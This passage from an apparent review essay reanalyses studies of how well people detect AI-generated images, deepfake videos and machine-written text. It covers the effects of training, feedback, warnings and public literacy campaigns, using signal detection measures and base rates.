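Suppose that the lesson adds L points and that set A is easier than set B by D points. Then:

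L − D = 1 (the group that started with set A)

L + D = 10 (the group that started with set B)

So L is 5.5 and D is 4.5. The reported 9 points are twice D, the difference in difficulty between the sets. The result for portraits shows that something is wrong, because the paper reports a gain of 39.8 points on pictures that analysts had judged with 69.3% accuracy before the lesson, which would put their accuracy at 109%.

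The published regression also gives the accuracy of each group on each set, so the lesson's effect can be calculated directly:

| Pictures | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, set A | 72% | 78% | +6 |
| All, set B | 68% | 73% | +5 |
| Photographs, set A | 67% | 71% | +4 |
| Photographs, set B | 61% | 63% | +2 |
| AI pictures, set A | 78% | 87% | +9 |
| AI pictures, set B | 77% | 84% | +7 |

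Analysts improved by about 8 points on AI pictures and 3 points on photographs, an average of about 5.5. The paper's breakdown by experience in digital forensics agrees with this smaller overall gain. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points among analysts with no experience, 5.4 among those with less than a year and 2.0 among those with more. The three groups were about the same size, so the average is again about 5.5.

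### Did the lesson only make analysts suspicious?

Even with the smaller gain, the lesson did more than raise suspicion. Kamali and colleagues calculated sensitivity and bias separately, using a method that does cancel out the difference between the sets. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = .003). Response bias (c) moved by 0.12 toward answering "AI", which could be due to chance.

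Before the lesson, analysts caught about 78% of the AI pictures and wrongly rejected 36% of the photographs. After it, they caught 8 percentage points more of the AI pictures and wrongly rejected about 33% of the photographs. If they had simply become more suspicious, the same gain would have meant rejecting about 48% of the photographs.

Chen and colleagues' face training raised d′ by about as much after one session (0.38) as the analysts' lesson did, but it shifted c by 0.31 toward "synthetic", and people rejected more real faces. In Rehman, Meier and colleagues' *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), which had 184 participants, the trained group also got better at synthetic faces but worse at real ones. The photographs in the analysts' lesson may explain the difference, or scenes with hands, objects and writing may offer more reliable clues than faces. Nobody has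 compared the same lesson with and without photographs.

Some of the gain may come from analysts remembering pictures. Five of the pictures in the second test, four of them AI-generated, had also appeared in the lesson. If analysts judged those four as accurately as the other AI pictures at first and perfectly afterwards, the four would account for about two of the 8 points gained on AI pictures. Kamali and colleagues repeated their analysis without the five pictures, but they report only the difference between the groups' improvements, so it is unclear how much the analysts' own gain changed. They also tested analysts only immediately after the lesson.

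Analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after every picture, but the paper gives no results for these ratings. It is unknown whether confidence rose by more than accuracy, or whether analysts got better at recognizing which answers to doubt. Some analysts explained their judgments more precisely after the lesson. Before it they tended to write things like "fingers" or "something looks off", and afterwards one noted that "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

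### Judging the same videos twice

*Fooling the Mind Twice* tested feedback without a lesson. Its 110 participants judged 40 celebrity clips twice, learning the right answer after each one, as in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment. They then did the same with 40 clips from the 2020 collection that Köbis and colleagues used. Half the clips in each set were fake.

| | Celebrity clips, round 1 | Celebrity clips, round 2 | 2020 collection, round 1 | 2020 collection, round 2 |
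|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 51.1% | 61.2% | 46.6% | 61.4% |
| Real clips called fake | 24.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 25.1% |
| Accuracy | 63.3% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| d′ | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| c | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.34 | +0.19 |

(Here d′ and c follow from the average rates.)

Accuracy rose by 4.7 and 8.6 points because people missed fewer fakes, while false alarms hardly changed. People also leaned less toward "real".

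The celebrity half of the experiment almost certainly uses the same data as Hashmi and colleagues' paper, so only the clips from the 2020 collection add a result. Participants in the two papers had the same mix of gender, native language and computer skills. Accuracy in both rounds matched between the papers to two decimal places, and average confidence differed by 0.03 points.

People may have raised their d′ by remembering the answers rather than by becoming more skilled. Suppose they remembered the right label for some clips and judged the rest exactly as well as before. They would have to remember only about five of the 40 labels to raise accuracy from 63.3% to 68.0%. For the 2020 collection, they would have to remember eight or nine.

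Memory alone doesn't quite explain the results for the celebrity clips. If people had remembered real and fake clips equally well, their false alarm rate would also have fallen by about three points, but it didn't fall. Perhaps they remembered the real clips less well than the fakes that had fooled them, or the feedback also made them more inclined to answer "fake".

In any case, participants remembered the labels poorly. Anyone who remembered every label would have scored 100% in the second round. Participants changed their answers on 27.6% of the celebrity clips and 32.9% of the others. They corrected about half of their mistakes (44% and 51%), but they also changed about a fifth of their right answers (18% and 20%), even though the website had marked those answers as right.

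Participants seem to have carried little skill over from the first set of videos to the second. Before reaching the 2020 collection, they had judged celebrity clips 80 times and seen the right label each time. Yet their first-round accuracy on the new clips was 59.5%, close to the 57.6% of Köbis and colleagues' participants, who had no feedback. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different clips from the collection and nobody judged the sets in the opposite order.

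### Feedback on items people haven't seen before

Testing people on new items after feedback prevents them from relying on remembered answers, and the results so far are mixed. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave one group of Americans ten practice pictures, with the right answer after each. Everyone then judged 15 different pictures, including some AI-generated ones from Midjourney and DALL-E 3. The practice group caught 60.0% of the fakes and an untrained group caught 61.3%. Both groups correctly identified 84% of the real pictures.

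Another group in that experiment read short descriptions of typical flaws, each with an example picture, and caught 74.3% of the fakes. Two weeks later, its lead over the untrained group had shrunk from 13 percentage points to 5, a lead that could be due to chance.

Feedback worked better with text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after each pair or only at the end. People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the others. Their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the others did not improve.

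This gain seems to have come from participants relying less on a bad rule. They tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and feedback weakened that habit. Memory can't explain the gain, because every pair was new, and neither can greater suspicion, because each pair contained exactly one AI passage.

Several things could explain why feedback helped with text but not with pictures. Ten practice pictures may be too few. In Müller and Choong's listening game, which also revealed the answer after every clip, accuracy rose from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% after the fifteenth, levelling off after about 20. Some of that rise may come from weaker players quitting. It is also easier to spot signs of machine generation by comparing two passages on the same topic than by learning that a single picture was fake. The text experiment measured accuracy while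 people were still getting feedback, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts.

### Does feedback improve confidence?

*Fooling the Mind Twice* reports overconfidence of 12 points for the celebrity clips and 13 for the 2020 collection. Both figures compare the single confidence rating for each set with accuracy over both rounds, and the gap changes if only one round is used:

| Confidence minus accuracy in | Celebrity clips | 2020 collection |
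|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14.3 points | 17.1 points |
| Round 2 | 9.7 points | 8.5 points |
| Both rounds | 12.0 points | 12.8 points |

The narrower gap in the second round doesn't show that feedback improved calibration, because both rows use the same confidence rating, given at the end. If one person would have said 85% after the first round and another 70%, and both said 78% at the end, the first would have become more realistic and the second more overconfident. The experiment would record the same number for both. The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether calibration changed.

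Milička and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after every answer. Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2) as without it (4.3), although accuracy was ten percentage points higher with feedback. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and they got fewer than half the pairs right when they gave the highest rating. With feedback, confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right, though that link was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups in how confidence related to accuracy is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

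This is a gain in insight, though a seven-point scale can't show whether calibration improved. People can make this gain without new self-knowledge. Those who rely on a misleading cue are wrong most often when they feel surest, as with the StyleGAN2 faces. Once feedback has weakened the rule about readable text, their most confident judgments are no longer their least accurate.

Feedback may also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Geissler and colleagues asked people once, after the test, how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. The untrained group averaged 68.0 and was right about 69% of the time. The group that had practised for ten rounds with feedback averaged 74.2 and was right about 68% of the time. The difference in confidence fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

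## Warnings that a video may be fake

A platform, newspaper or government agency can warn people in seconds that deepfakes exist, or that they are about to see one, without the longer training needed to explain how to recognise it. Several experiments suggest that such warnings make people doubt genuine videos as well as fake ones, and none shows clearly that a general warning helps people tell the two apart. One such warning, a text about the dangers of deepfakes in Köbis and colleagues' experiment, had no detectable effect on accuracy or bias.

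### Five clips of Tom Cruise

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, tested 1,080 British residents on clips of the actor Tom Cruise, including a polished deepfake by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. The researchers excluded people who had already seen the deepfake. Everyone first watched a one-minute interview with Cruise to learn how he looks and talks, and then watched five clips. One group saw only genuine clips. A second group saw four of the same clips and the deepfake. A third group also saw the deepfake, but the researchers had warned them that at least one of the five clips was fake.

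Lewis and colleagues asked the two unwarned groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Among those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be up to about five points higher among those who saw the deepfake. A few viewers may have noticed it, since it was the second most common choice, after a genuine clip, when people said which clip had seemed odd.

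Viewers who already knew about deepfakes were about 14 percentage points more likely than others to report something odd even when every clip was genuine. They were therefore more suspicious, but the experiment gave no reliable evidence that they were better at noticing the fake.

In the warned group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake. The rest wrongly picked at least one genuine clip, with 33% picking a single genuine clip and 45% picking several clips.

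The 21.6% figure understates how well these people did. Someone who judged each clip separately and was right 74% of the time would get all five right only 22% of the time. Among people who picked a single clip, 39.3% picked the deepfake, about twice what guessing would give. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the 45% who picked several clips may have become suspicious of genuine videos too. But the warning was about "at least one" video, so picking two was a sensible hedge for anyone unsure.

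The experiment can't show whether the warning changed sensitivity (d′) or bias (c), because the researchers asked the warned and unwarned groups different questions.

### A warning above a political video

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 Americans a video in 2020 of a fictional politician, played by an actor, who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version.

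Half of each group saw a warning above the clip that deepfakes can convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not mention the clip itself. At the end, participants rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3.

Without the warning, participants could not tell the deepfake from the real recording. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the real recording, or about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. If we treat these as changes in z(H) and z(F), the warning moved c by about 0.4 toward "fake" and changed d′ by about −0.2. The drop in d′ could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

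Ternovski and colleagues then ran an experiment about a real politician, Mitt Romney, with 1,925 Americans who knew he was a Republican. They used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position in his party. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion by 14.1 points. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not make a deepfake of Romney, so this experiment measures false alarms but not correct detections.

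Ternovski and colleagues compare their warning to a news report about deepfakes. But people may reasonably take a warning directly above a clip as a hint about that clip, and a news report seen last week gives no such hint. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may fade with time, or grow as people see more warnings.

Deepfakes can also create doubt without any warning. Ternovski and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which 2,005 British adults watched a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is impersonating Obama. Others saw a version that ended before the reveal. Between 15% and 17% of each group believed Obama had made the insult, but 35% to 37% of those who missed the reveal were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw it.

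People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The estimated loss of trust through uncertainty was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale, and every group watched a deepfake, so there was no comparison group without one. The experiment is good evidence that deepfakes leave people uncertain, but weak evidence that they damage trust in news.

### Later tests of general warnings

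Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how someone could use ChatGPT and Midjourney to produce a false news story that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four were genuine and four were false and made with AI tools.

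| Group | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Video about AI art | about 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Video about AI disinformation | 0.14 | −0.22 |

(The paper prints a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, which lies outside its own confidence interval. The middle of that interval is about 0.20.)

Neither video reliably improved d′. Tulin and colleagues report that the disinformation video made people more likely to call news false, by roughly four percentage points. For that result, they analyzed more than 7,000 answers as if they were independent, although each person gave eight. When they compared c person by person, the three groups did not differ reliably (p = .117). The shift is in the same direction as in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, but it is small and uncertain.

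Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared general and specific warnings. In an experiment in April 2023, Americans watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a face-swapped version made with DeepFaceLab. A general warning told people to be aware that deepfakes exist, while a specific warning said that this video had been flagged as one, even when it was real. Participants then rated from −3 to +3 whether the video was a deepfake and whether the man was guilty:

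| Warning | Real video: is it a deepfake? | Deepfake: is it a deepfake? | Real video: is he guilty? | Deepfake: is he guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.33 | +0.27 | +2.18 | +2.14 |
| General | −0.18 | +0.18 | +1.49 | +0.73 |
| Specific | +0.97 | +1.88 | +1.29 | +0.62 |

The general warning did not make people think that either video was a deepfake, but it made them less sure that the man was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky infer that general warnings make people cynical about video, and they advise against using them at all. But people may have discounted the fake more than the real recording. The warning lowered belief in his guilt by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by only 0.69 for the real video, though with about 40 people per group, that difference could be chance.

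This result is hard to reconcile with Ternovski and colleagues' finding that a similar warning made people much more likely to think a real video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants may have had less room to become suspicious, since even without a warning they rated both videos slightly above the midpoint. Clark and Lewandowsky also used much smaller samples.

The specific warning worked better. It raised the deepfake rating by 1.61 points when it was true and by 0.64 when it was false, so people seem to have combined the warning with what they saw. But about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway when they judged the man guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional story may have confused some people about what to treat as evidence.

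### The precedent of false news

Researchers had already found the same problem with written misinformation. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on "inoculation" games, which teach players the tricks behind fake news, and found that the games mainly made players more inclined to call headlines false. According to Tulin and colleagues, Hoes and colleagues found in 2024 that widely used interventions against misinformation also increased scepticism toward accurate information.

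Defenders of these interventions can point to experiments in which belief in false stories fell further than belief in true ones, a gap they call discernment. But this gap can widen even if people get no better at telling true stories from false ones. Suppose someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 leans heavily toward answering "true" (c = +1). They reject 31% of false stories and 7% of true ones, a gap of 24 points. If a warning removes the lean, they reject 69% of false stories and 31% of true ones, a gap of 38 points, although d′ is still 1.

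The defenders still have a point, because this person now makes fewer mistakes when half the stories are false. Removing a strong bias toward one answer can help even if the person gets no better at telling true stories from false ones. The benefit shrinks or disappears in real news, where false stories are a minority.

Defenders also argue that teaching people what to look for works better than only warning them, and three findings support such teaching. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, found that tips on recognising AI-generated pictures made people more discerning about headlines. In an article carried by The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Geissler and colleagues, discussed earlier, found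 that short descriptions of flaws helped people catch a larger share of fakes without reducing their trust in real pictures.

### The liar's dividend

If people know that videos can be faked, someone caught on a genuine video can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. Ternovski and colleagues recount that some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. They also describe a Pennsylvania case in which police accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation.

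In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults to test how well politicians can dismiss real scandals as fake. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or, in two of the experiments, from a video. They then read a response in which the politician claimed that the story was false or the video a deepfake. In some versions the politician also said that people can't know what is true any more, and in others they blamed opponents and rallied supporters.

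| Evidence of the scandal | Gain from claiming uncertainty | Gain from rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Video | None reliable in two experiments | Reliable in one experiment of two |

(The gains are in support for the politician, compared with saying nothing.)

For written reports, Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* puts the drop in opposition to the politician at 10 to 12 percentage points. In the experiment with the clearest question about belief, 44% of people believed the scandal when the politician said nothing, and about 35% believed it after either claim.

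Much of the support politicians gain by calling a story misinformation may come from the denial itself. Schiff and colleagues found that these claims gained politicians slightly more support than a plain denial, but the difference could be due to chance. The claims also had no reliable effect on trust in the media compared with silence.

Politicians' false claims that a genuine video was a deepfake mostly failed to discredit it. The one exception was in the later of the two video experiments, in November 2022, and Brookings suggests that such claims may become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues caution that different wording may explain part of the gap between the text and video results, since calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody deliberately made it.

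A newer experiment suggests that politicians can benefit from calling real video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people video evidence of a political scandal, followed by either a false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, the politician got better ratings after the deepfake claim than after the apology, and people were more likely to think the genuine video was manipulated. However, an apology confirms that the video is real, so the comparison exaggerates how much doubt the claim created. A group that heard no response would give a fairer baseline.

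None of these experiments varied whether people had been warned about deepfakes beforehand. Warnings plausibly increase the liar's dividend, but the evidence is indirect. Warnings make people doubt genuine videos, and a liar who calls a genuine video fake relies on that doubt.

### Confidence after a warning

A warning could help viewers even if it didn't change any of their answers. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, viewers of the 2020 deepfake clips were right 58% of the time and rated their confidence at 78%. If a warning had lowered their confidence to about 60%, they would have been much better calibrated, even with the same d′ and c. They might also have been more willing to check a clip before acting on it.

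The experiments on warnings alone don't show whether this happens. Lewis and colleagues measured confidence and found no clear link between it and accuracy. Of the warned viewers with high confidence, 23.1% picked only the deepfake, compared with 20.9% of those with medium confidence and 22.2% of those with low confidence. Of the people who said the deepfake was obvious, 17.9% were right, compared with 24.0% of those who said it was not, though this difference could be chance. Each person gave only one verdict, so the test could detect only a strong link. No unwarned group answered the same questions, so the effect of the warning on confidence is unknown.

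Ternovski and colleagues' scale combines whether people thought a video was real or fake with how certain they were, but the share who chose the neutral midpoint gives a rough idea of how the warning affected certainty. With the warning, that share rose from 32.1% to 38.9% for the fictional politician's deepfake but fell from 45.9% to 40.6% for the Romney clip. Warned people were therefore not consistently less certain, and some had become surer that a genuine clip was fake.

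The closest evidence on confidence concerns tips for spotting deepfakes. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) compared a warning, tips on technique and a combination of the two among American residents. The tips improved detection and also raised self-efficacy, people's belief in their ability to do the task. A week later, detection accuracy was still high, but self-efficacy had fallen in some groups. Self-efficacy is not a predicted score, so the experiment can't show whether people's belief in their ability rose in line with their skill.

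### When more suspicion makes sense

Many people lean toward "real", so making them more suspicious could in principle correct a mistake. Whether it does depends on how many fakes they meet and what each kind of error costs. Signal detection theory gives the best cut-off for a person with a given d′:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share real × cost of doubting a real clip) / (share fake × cost of believing a fake)]

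When half the clips are fake and both errors are equally bad, the best c is 0. Köbis and colleagues' participants had a c of +0.52, so they were too trusting for that test. With their d′ of 0.48, that c would be best if about 44% of clips were fake. If the share were lower and the errors still equally bad, they should lean even more toward "real".

If instead 50 of 1,000 clips were fake, these participants would catch 20 of the fakes and wrongly doubt 237 real clips. Without their lean toward "real", they would catch 30 fakes and doubt 384 real clips. Each extra fake caught would mean wrongly doubting about 15 more real clips, so the added suspicion is worthwhile only if believing a fake is at least 15 times as bad as doubting a real clip.

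Checking whether a video is real is unlikely to be worthwhile for someone scrolling through entertainment, but it easily is for someone whose "boss" asks for an urgent bank transfer on a video call. Calling back takes a minute, and a mistake could cost a fortune. The worse people are at telling real from fake, the less the video itself should affect their decision to check. Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to make a related point: if viewers do no better than chance, a clip they judge to be fake is no more likely to be fake than any other clip. Such viewers should decide whether to check based on what is at stake.

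Tulin and colleagues suggest that scepticism may do less harm if it leads people to verify what they see. A voter who wrongly dismisses a genuine video loses true information about a politician, but looking for a second source takes only a little time. People don't seem to check automatically, though. In the British experiment with the Obama deepfake, a third of the participants were unsure whether he had really said the insult, but only 35 of the 2,005 reported looking for more information after watching.

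## Public AI-literacy campaigns

Police forces, schools, charities and technology companies now run campaigns to prepare the public for synthetic media. Their advice ranges from looking for flaws to distrusting one's own eyes and checking the source. None of the campaigns described here appears to have published a test of whether people became better at telling real items from synthetic ones. Microsoft came closest when it asked 14,800 people about their ability before and after a picture quiz, but it asked a different question the second time.

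### What the campaigns teach

In November 2025, Essex Police and the mobile network EE launched "Fake or Real? Know the Deal" for young people and their parents. EE's web page for the campaign, *Fake or Real?*, gives parents advice on teaching children to check a source before sharing and to notice signs of fakery such as unnatural movements or mismatched audio. The page also points families to Report Remove, a free service that gets sexual images of children taken off the internet.

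Three English police forces had adopted the campaign by September 2026, according to Lancashire Police's *Fake or Real?* (2026). The force hopes to give families the "confidence and knowledge" to use technology safely. If that includes confidence in spotting fakes, the goal is doubtful, because people in most of the experiments were already more confident than their accuracy justified. But much of the campaign's advice, such as how to get an image removed, is useful even to people who can't spot a fake.

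School programmes differ in how much they rely on pupils to spot fakes by eye. BBC Bitesize, the BBC's education service, launched a six-part series called Solve the Story in schools in January 2026. QA Education reports that it will help teenagers verify sources, spot fakes and understand how misleading stories spread. In the teachers' notes, BBC Bitesize suggests asking pupils how they will verify AI-generated material in future, and links to guides on spotting deepfakes.

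Oak National Academy, which supplies free lessons to English schools, is much less optimistic about people's ability to spot AI images. Its lesson for ten- and eleven-year-olds, *Recognising fake and AI-generated images* (2026), lists as a common misconception the belief that people can identify AI images by looking closely. Pupils learn instead to ask whether a picture seems plausible and to get help from trusted adults. The final quiz tests whether they remember that AI images are difficult to identify. It contains no pictures to judge, so a pupil could get full marks and still trust every fake or doubt every real photograph.

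Advice on fraud has the same split. *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a guide from the American Bankers Association Foundation and the FBI, asks readers to look for blurry features, too much or too little blinking, odd teeth and unnatural shadows. It also recommends calling trusted numbers and agreeing on codewords with family. *AI scams*, from the British charity Age UK, mentions mismatched lips and robotic voices but warns readers not to rely on spotting them, because the best fakes look perfect. It no longer recommends testing video callers by asking them to turn their head or wave a hand, because fakes can now pass that test.

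A Surrey Police leaflet (2025) gives a broader warning, "Don't believe everything you see and hear". This is similar to the general warnings that made people doubt genuine videos in some experiments, though the leaflet also describes particular scams.

### Public quizzes

Quizzes let people find out how good they are at spotting synthetic media. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one in *Week 32* (2026), with three pictures each of streets, landscapes and people. Readers guess which are real, then see the answers and the telltale features. The quiz includes real photographs, as the intelligence analysts' lesson did.

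Public quizzes often produce headlines that exaggerate how badly people did. Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, reports that 70% of people misclassified at least one of its videos. Even a fairly good judge will often get one wrong, as with the five clips of Tom Cruise. Reporting the share of videos people judged correctly, separately for real and fake ones, would be more informative.

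The largest quiz is Microsoft's "Real or Not", which Roca and colleagues analysed. Each game shows 15 pictures drawn at random from about 350 real images and 700 synthetic ones, mostly from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Midjourney v6. The team wanted to show players how hard spotting fakes can be, but included both easy and difficult ones to avoid biasing the result.

In one week of August 2024, players recognised 63% of the AI pictures. Based on the published totals, they also mistook about 41% of the real ones for AI, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.56 and almost no bias towards either answer. About two thirds of the pictures were synthetic, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%, better than the 62% that players averaged. A player's score therefore depends on both skill and willingness to answer "AI", and a suspicious player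 could easily mistake a good score for proof of skill.

The three pictures that fooled the most players were all real and came from the United States national archives. Only 12.6% of players correctly judged a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter made a helicopter's blades look still. The game doesn't record confidence, so it can't show whether players were most confident about pictures like that one.

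UNSW Sydney has a free demonstration of the face task that Dunn and colleagues gave to super-recognisers. Gilbert says people need to update their assumptions, because rules they learned from older generators no longer work. According to the release, spotting AI faces may not be easy to teach, although Dawel, who worked on the super-recogniser experiment, has since reported large gains from training. The demonstration probably gives people a fair idea of how well they judge one kind of face without training.

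### Does a quiz make people less sure of themselves?

Someone who scores badly on a quiz might become less confident without getting any better at spotting fakes. As with warnings, the drop in confidence alone could be useful, but there is little evidence for this.

The closest test is in Microsoft's *Global Online Safety Survey* (2025), which covered teenagers and adults in 15 countries in July and August 2024. Before the test, 46% of respondents agreed that they could tell real images from AI-generated ones online. Respondents then judged nine pictures, five synthetic and four real, which came from the "Real or Not" quiz according to Microsoft's *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025). They got 38% right. Afterwards, 73% said that telling the difference was at least somewhat hard, and 9% found it easy.

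The apparent collapse in confidence comes from comparing answers to two different questions. People rated their own ability before the quiz and the difficulty of the task afterwards, and someone can consistently think that a task is hard and that they can do it. The quiz question also told respondents that AI images were getting harder to spot, which may have prompted some of the later answers. Microsoft does not report telling people their scores, and respondents did not judge a second set of pictures, so the survey can't show how feedback affects confidence or accuracy.

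The 38% score is also a poor measure of people's general ability. Careless answers would have pulled it toward 50%, so the nine pictures must have been misleading. On average, respondents correctly identified 35% of the fakes and wrongly called 58% of the real pictures fake, a d′ of about −0.6. Players of the full game, who judged a wider selection from the same quiz in the same summer, were right 62% of the time.

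Experiments with feedback don't show a general fall in confidence either. Geissler and colleagues' practice group ended up no less confident than the untrained group, but it received feedback on individual answers, and a final score may work differently. Xue and colleagues asked participants to estimate their score and rank again after the last video, and only then showed them their results. They could have tested the effect of the score simply, by asking once more after the results and then showing a new set of videos. This would have measured whether the score changed people's confidence and whether it changed their skill.

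Confidence may be falling anyway. Microsoft (2026) reports that the share of people who believe they can identify deepfakes dropped from 46% in one survey to 25% in the next. Ynetnews' *Microsoft report warns teens struggle to spot deepfakes as AI use rises* presented the same figures as the share of teenagers who correctly identified deepfakes. But the 46% came from the question about belief, so the drop is in confidence. If skill stayed the same, the drop may even be an improvement, since fewer people are now overconfident.

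### People who don't think they need help

Most campaigns depend on people choosing to read a guide or play a quiz, and people who already think they are good at spotting fakes have little reason to do so. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) found that people who overrated their ability to recognise false news tended to be more susceptible to it. In two surveys in 2018, 8,285 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines as they would appear on Facebook and estimated how well they could recognise false news compared with other people. The study did not test whether people could recognise AI-generated material.

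About 90% of respondents thought they were above average, and they ranked themselves 22 percentiles too high on average. Their self-ratings barely correlated with their scores (0.08 and 0.10). The lowest-scoring quarter placed themselves at about the 63rd percentile and the highest-scoring quarter at about the 74th. Because self-ratings varied so little with scores, low scorers were bound to look the most overconfident, as with the estimates in Köbis and colleagues' experiment.

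The study's data on behaviour are more useful, because the researchers could see which websites some respondents had visited. About 6.5% of people in the first survey had visited a false news site. Very overconfident people (at the 95th percentile) were about six percentage points more likely to have done so than very underconfident people (at the 5th). Overconfident people were also more willing to like or share false stories.

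Lyons and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether overconfidence caused any of this. They defined it as a person's self-rated rank minus their actual rank, so low skill raises it automatically, and part of the link with behaviour may come from low skill alone. They still found some link in a second analysis that separated overconfidence from skill. The website result did not reappear in their second survey, which had fewer people with browsing data.

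The advice "if in doubt, check" doesn't prompt people who feel sure to check, and Xue and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly were especially overconfident. A rule that doesn't depend on doubt, such as always calling back when a relative asks for money, works for confident people too, if they follow it.

### When fakes are rare

A campaign can also do harm by making people suspicious of the real pictures that they see every day. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 20 are synthetic. At first they call 50% of the synthetic pictures and 30% of the real ones fake. A warning might raise these rates to 70% and 50%, while good training might raise the first to 70% and leave the second alone:

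| | d′ | c | Fakes flagged (of 20) | Real pictures flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.52 | +0.26 | 10 | 294 | 3.3% |
| After a warning | 0.52 | −0.26 | 14 | 490 | 2.8% |
| After training | 1.05 | 0.00 | 14 | 294 | 4.5% |

A person who is warned and a person who is trained catch the same number of fakes, but the warned person doubts 196 more real pictures than before, or 49 for each extra fake caught, while the trained person doubts no more real pictures than before.

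Even so, the training looks less impressive here than it would in an experiment. It doubled d′, more than most training on faces achieved, but this person still flags 21 real pictures for every fake caught. For half of the flags to be right at a 70% hit rate, this person could wrongly flag only about 1.4% of real pictures, which would take a d′ of about 2.7. Rare fakes are a problem for software too. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detector is right over 95% of the time on both real and fake pictures. At exactly 95%, it would catch 19 of the 20 fakes and flag 49 real pictures.

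### What each mistake costs

Whether catching one fake justifies 49 extra doubts depends on what the pictures are for. In fraud it usually does, because 49 unnecessary phone calls would be worth making to stop one theft of someone's savings. Surrey Police cite figures from Action Fraud, then Britain's fraud reporting centre, that victims lost over £10 million in 2024 to investment schemes advertised with deepfakes of influential people. The ABA Foundation's guide gives a much larger figure, $50.5 billion since 2020, but that covers every kind of fraud reported to the FBI.

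In news, the two mistakes are closer in harm, and few people would accept losing 49 true reports to avoid one false one. In October 2025 the British MP George Freeman reported a fake video in which he seemed to announce that he was joining another party, according to the BBC's *Police and EE join forces to advise on deepfakes*. Viewers who believed it were misinformed about their representative, but viewers who wrongly dismiss a genuine recording, as some did with the Romney clip, are misinformed too. That second mistake is easy to overlook because nobody suffers for it at the time.

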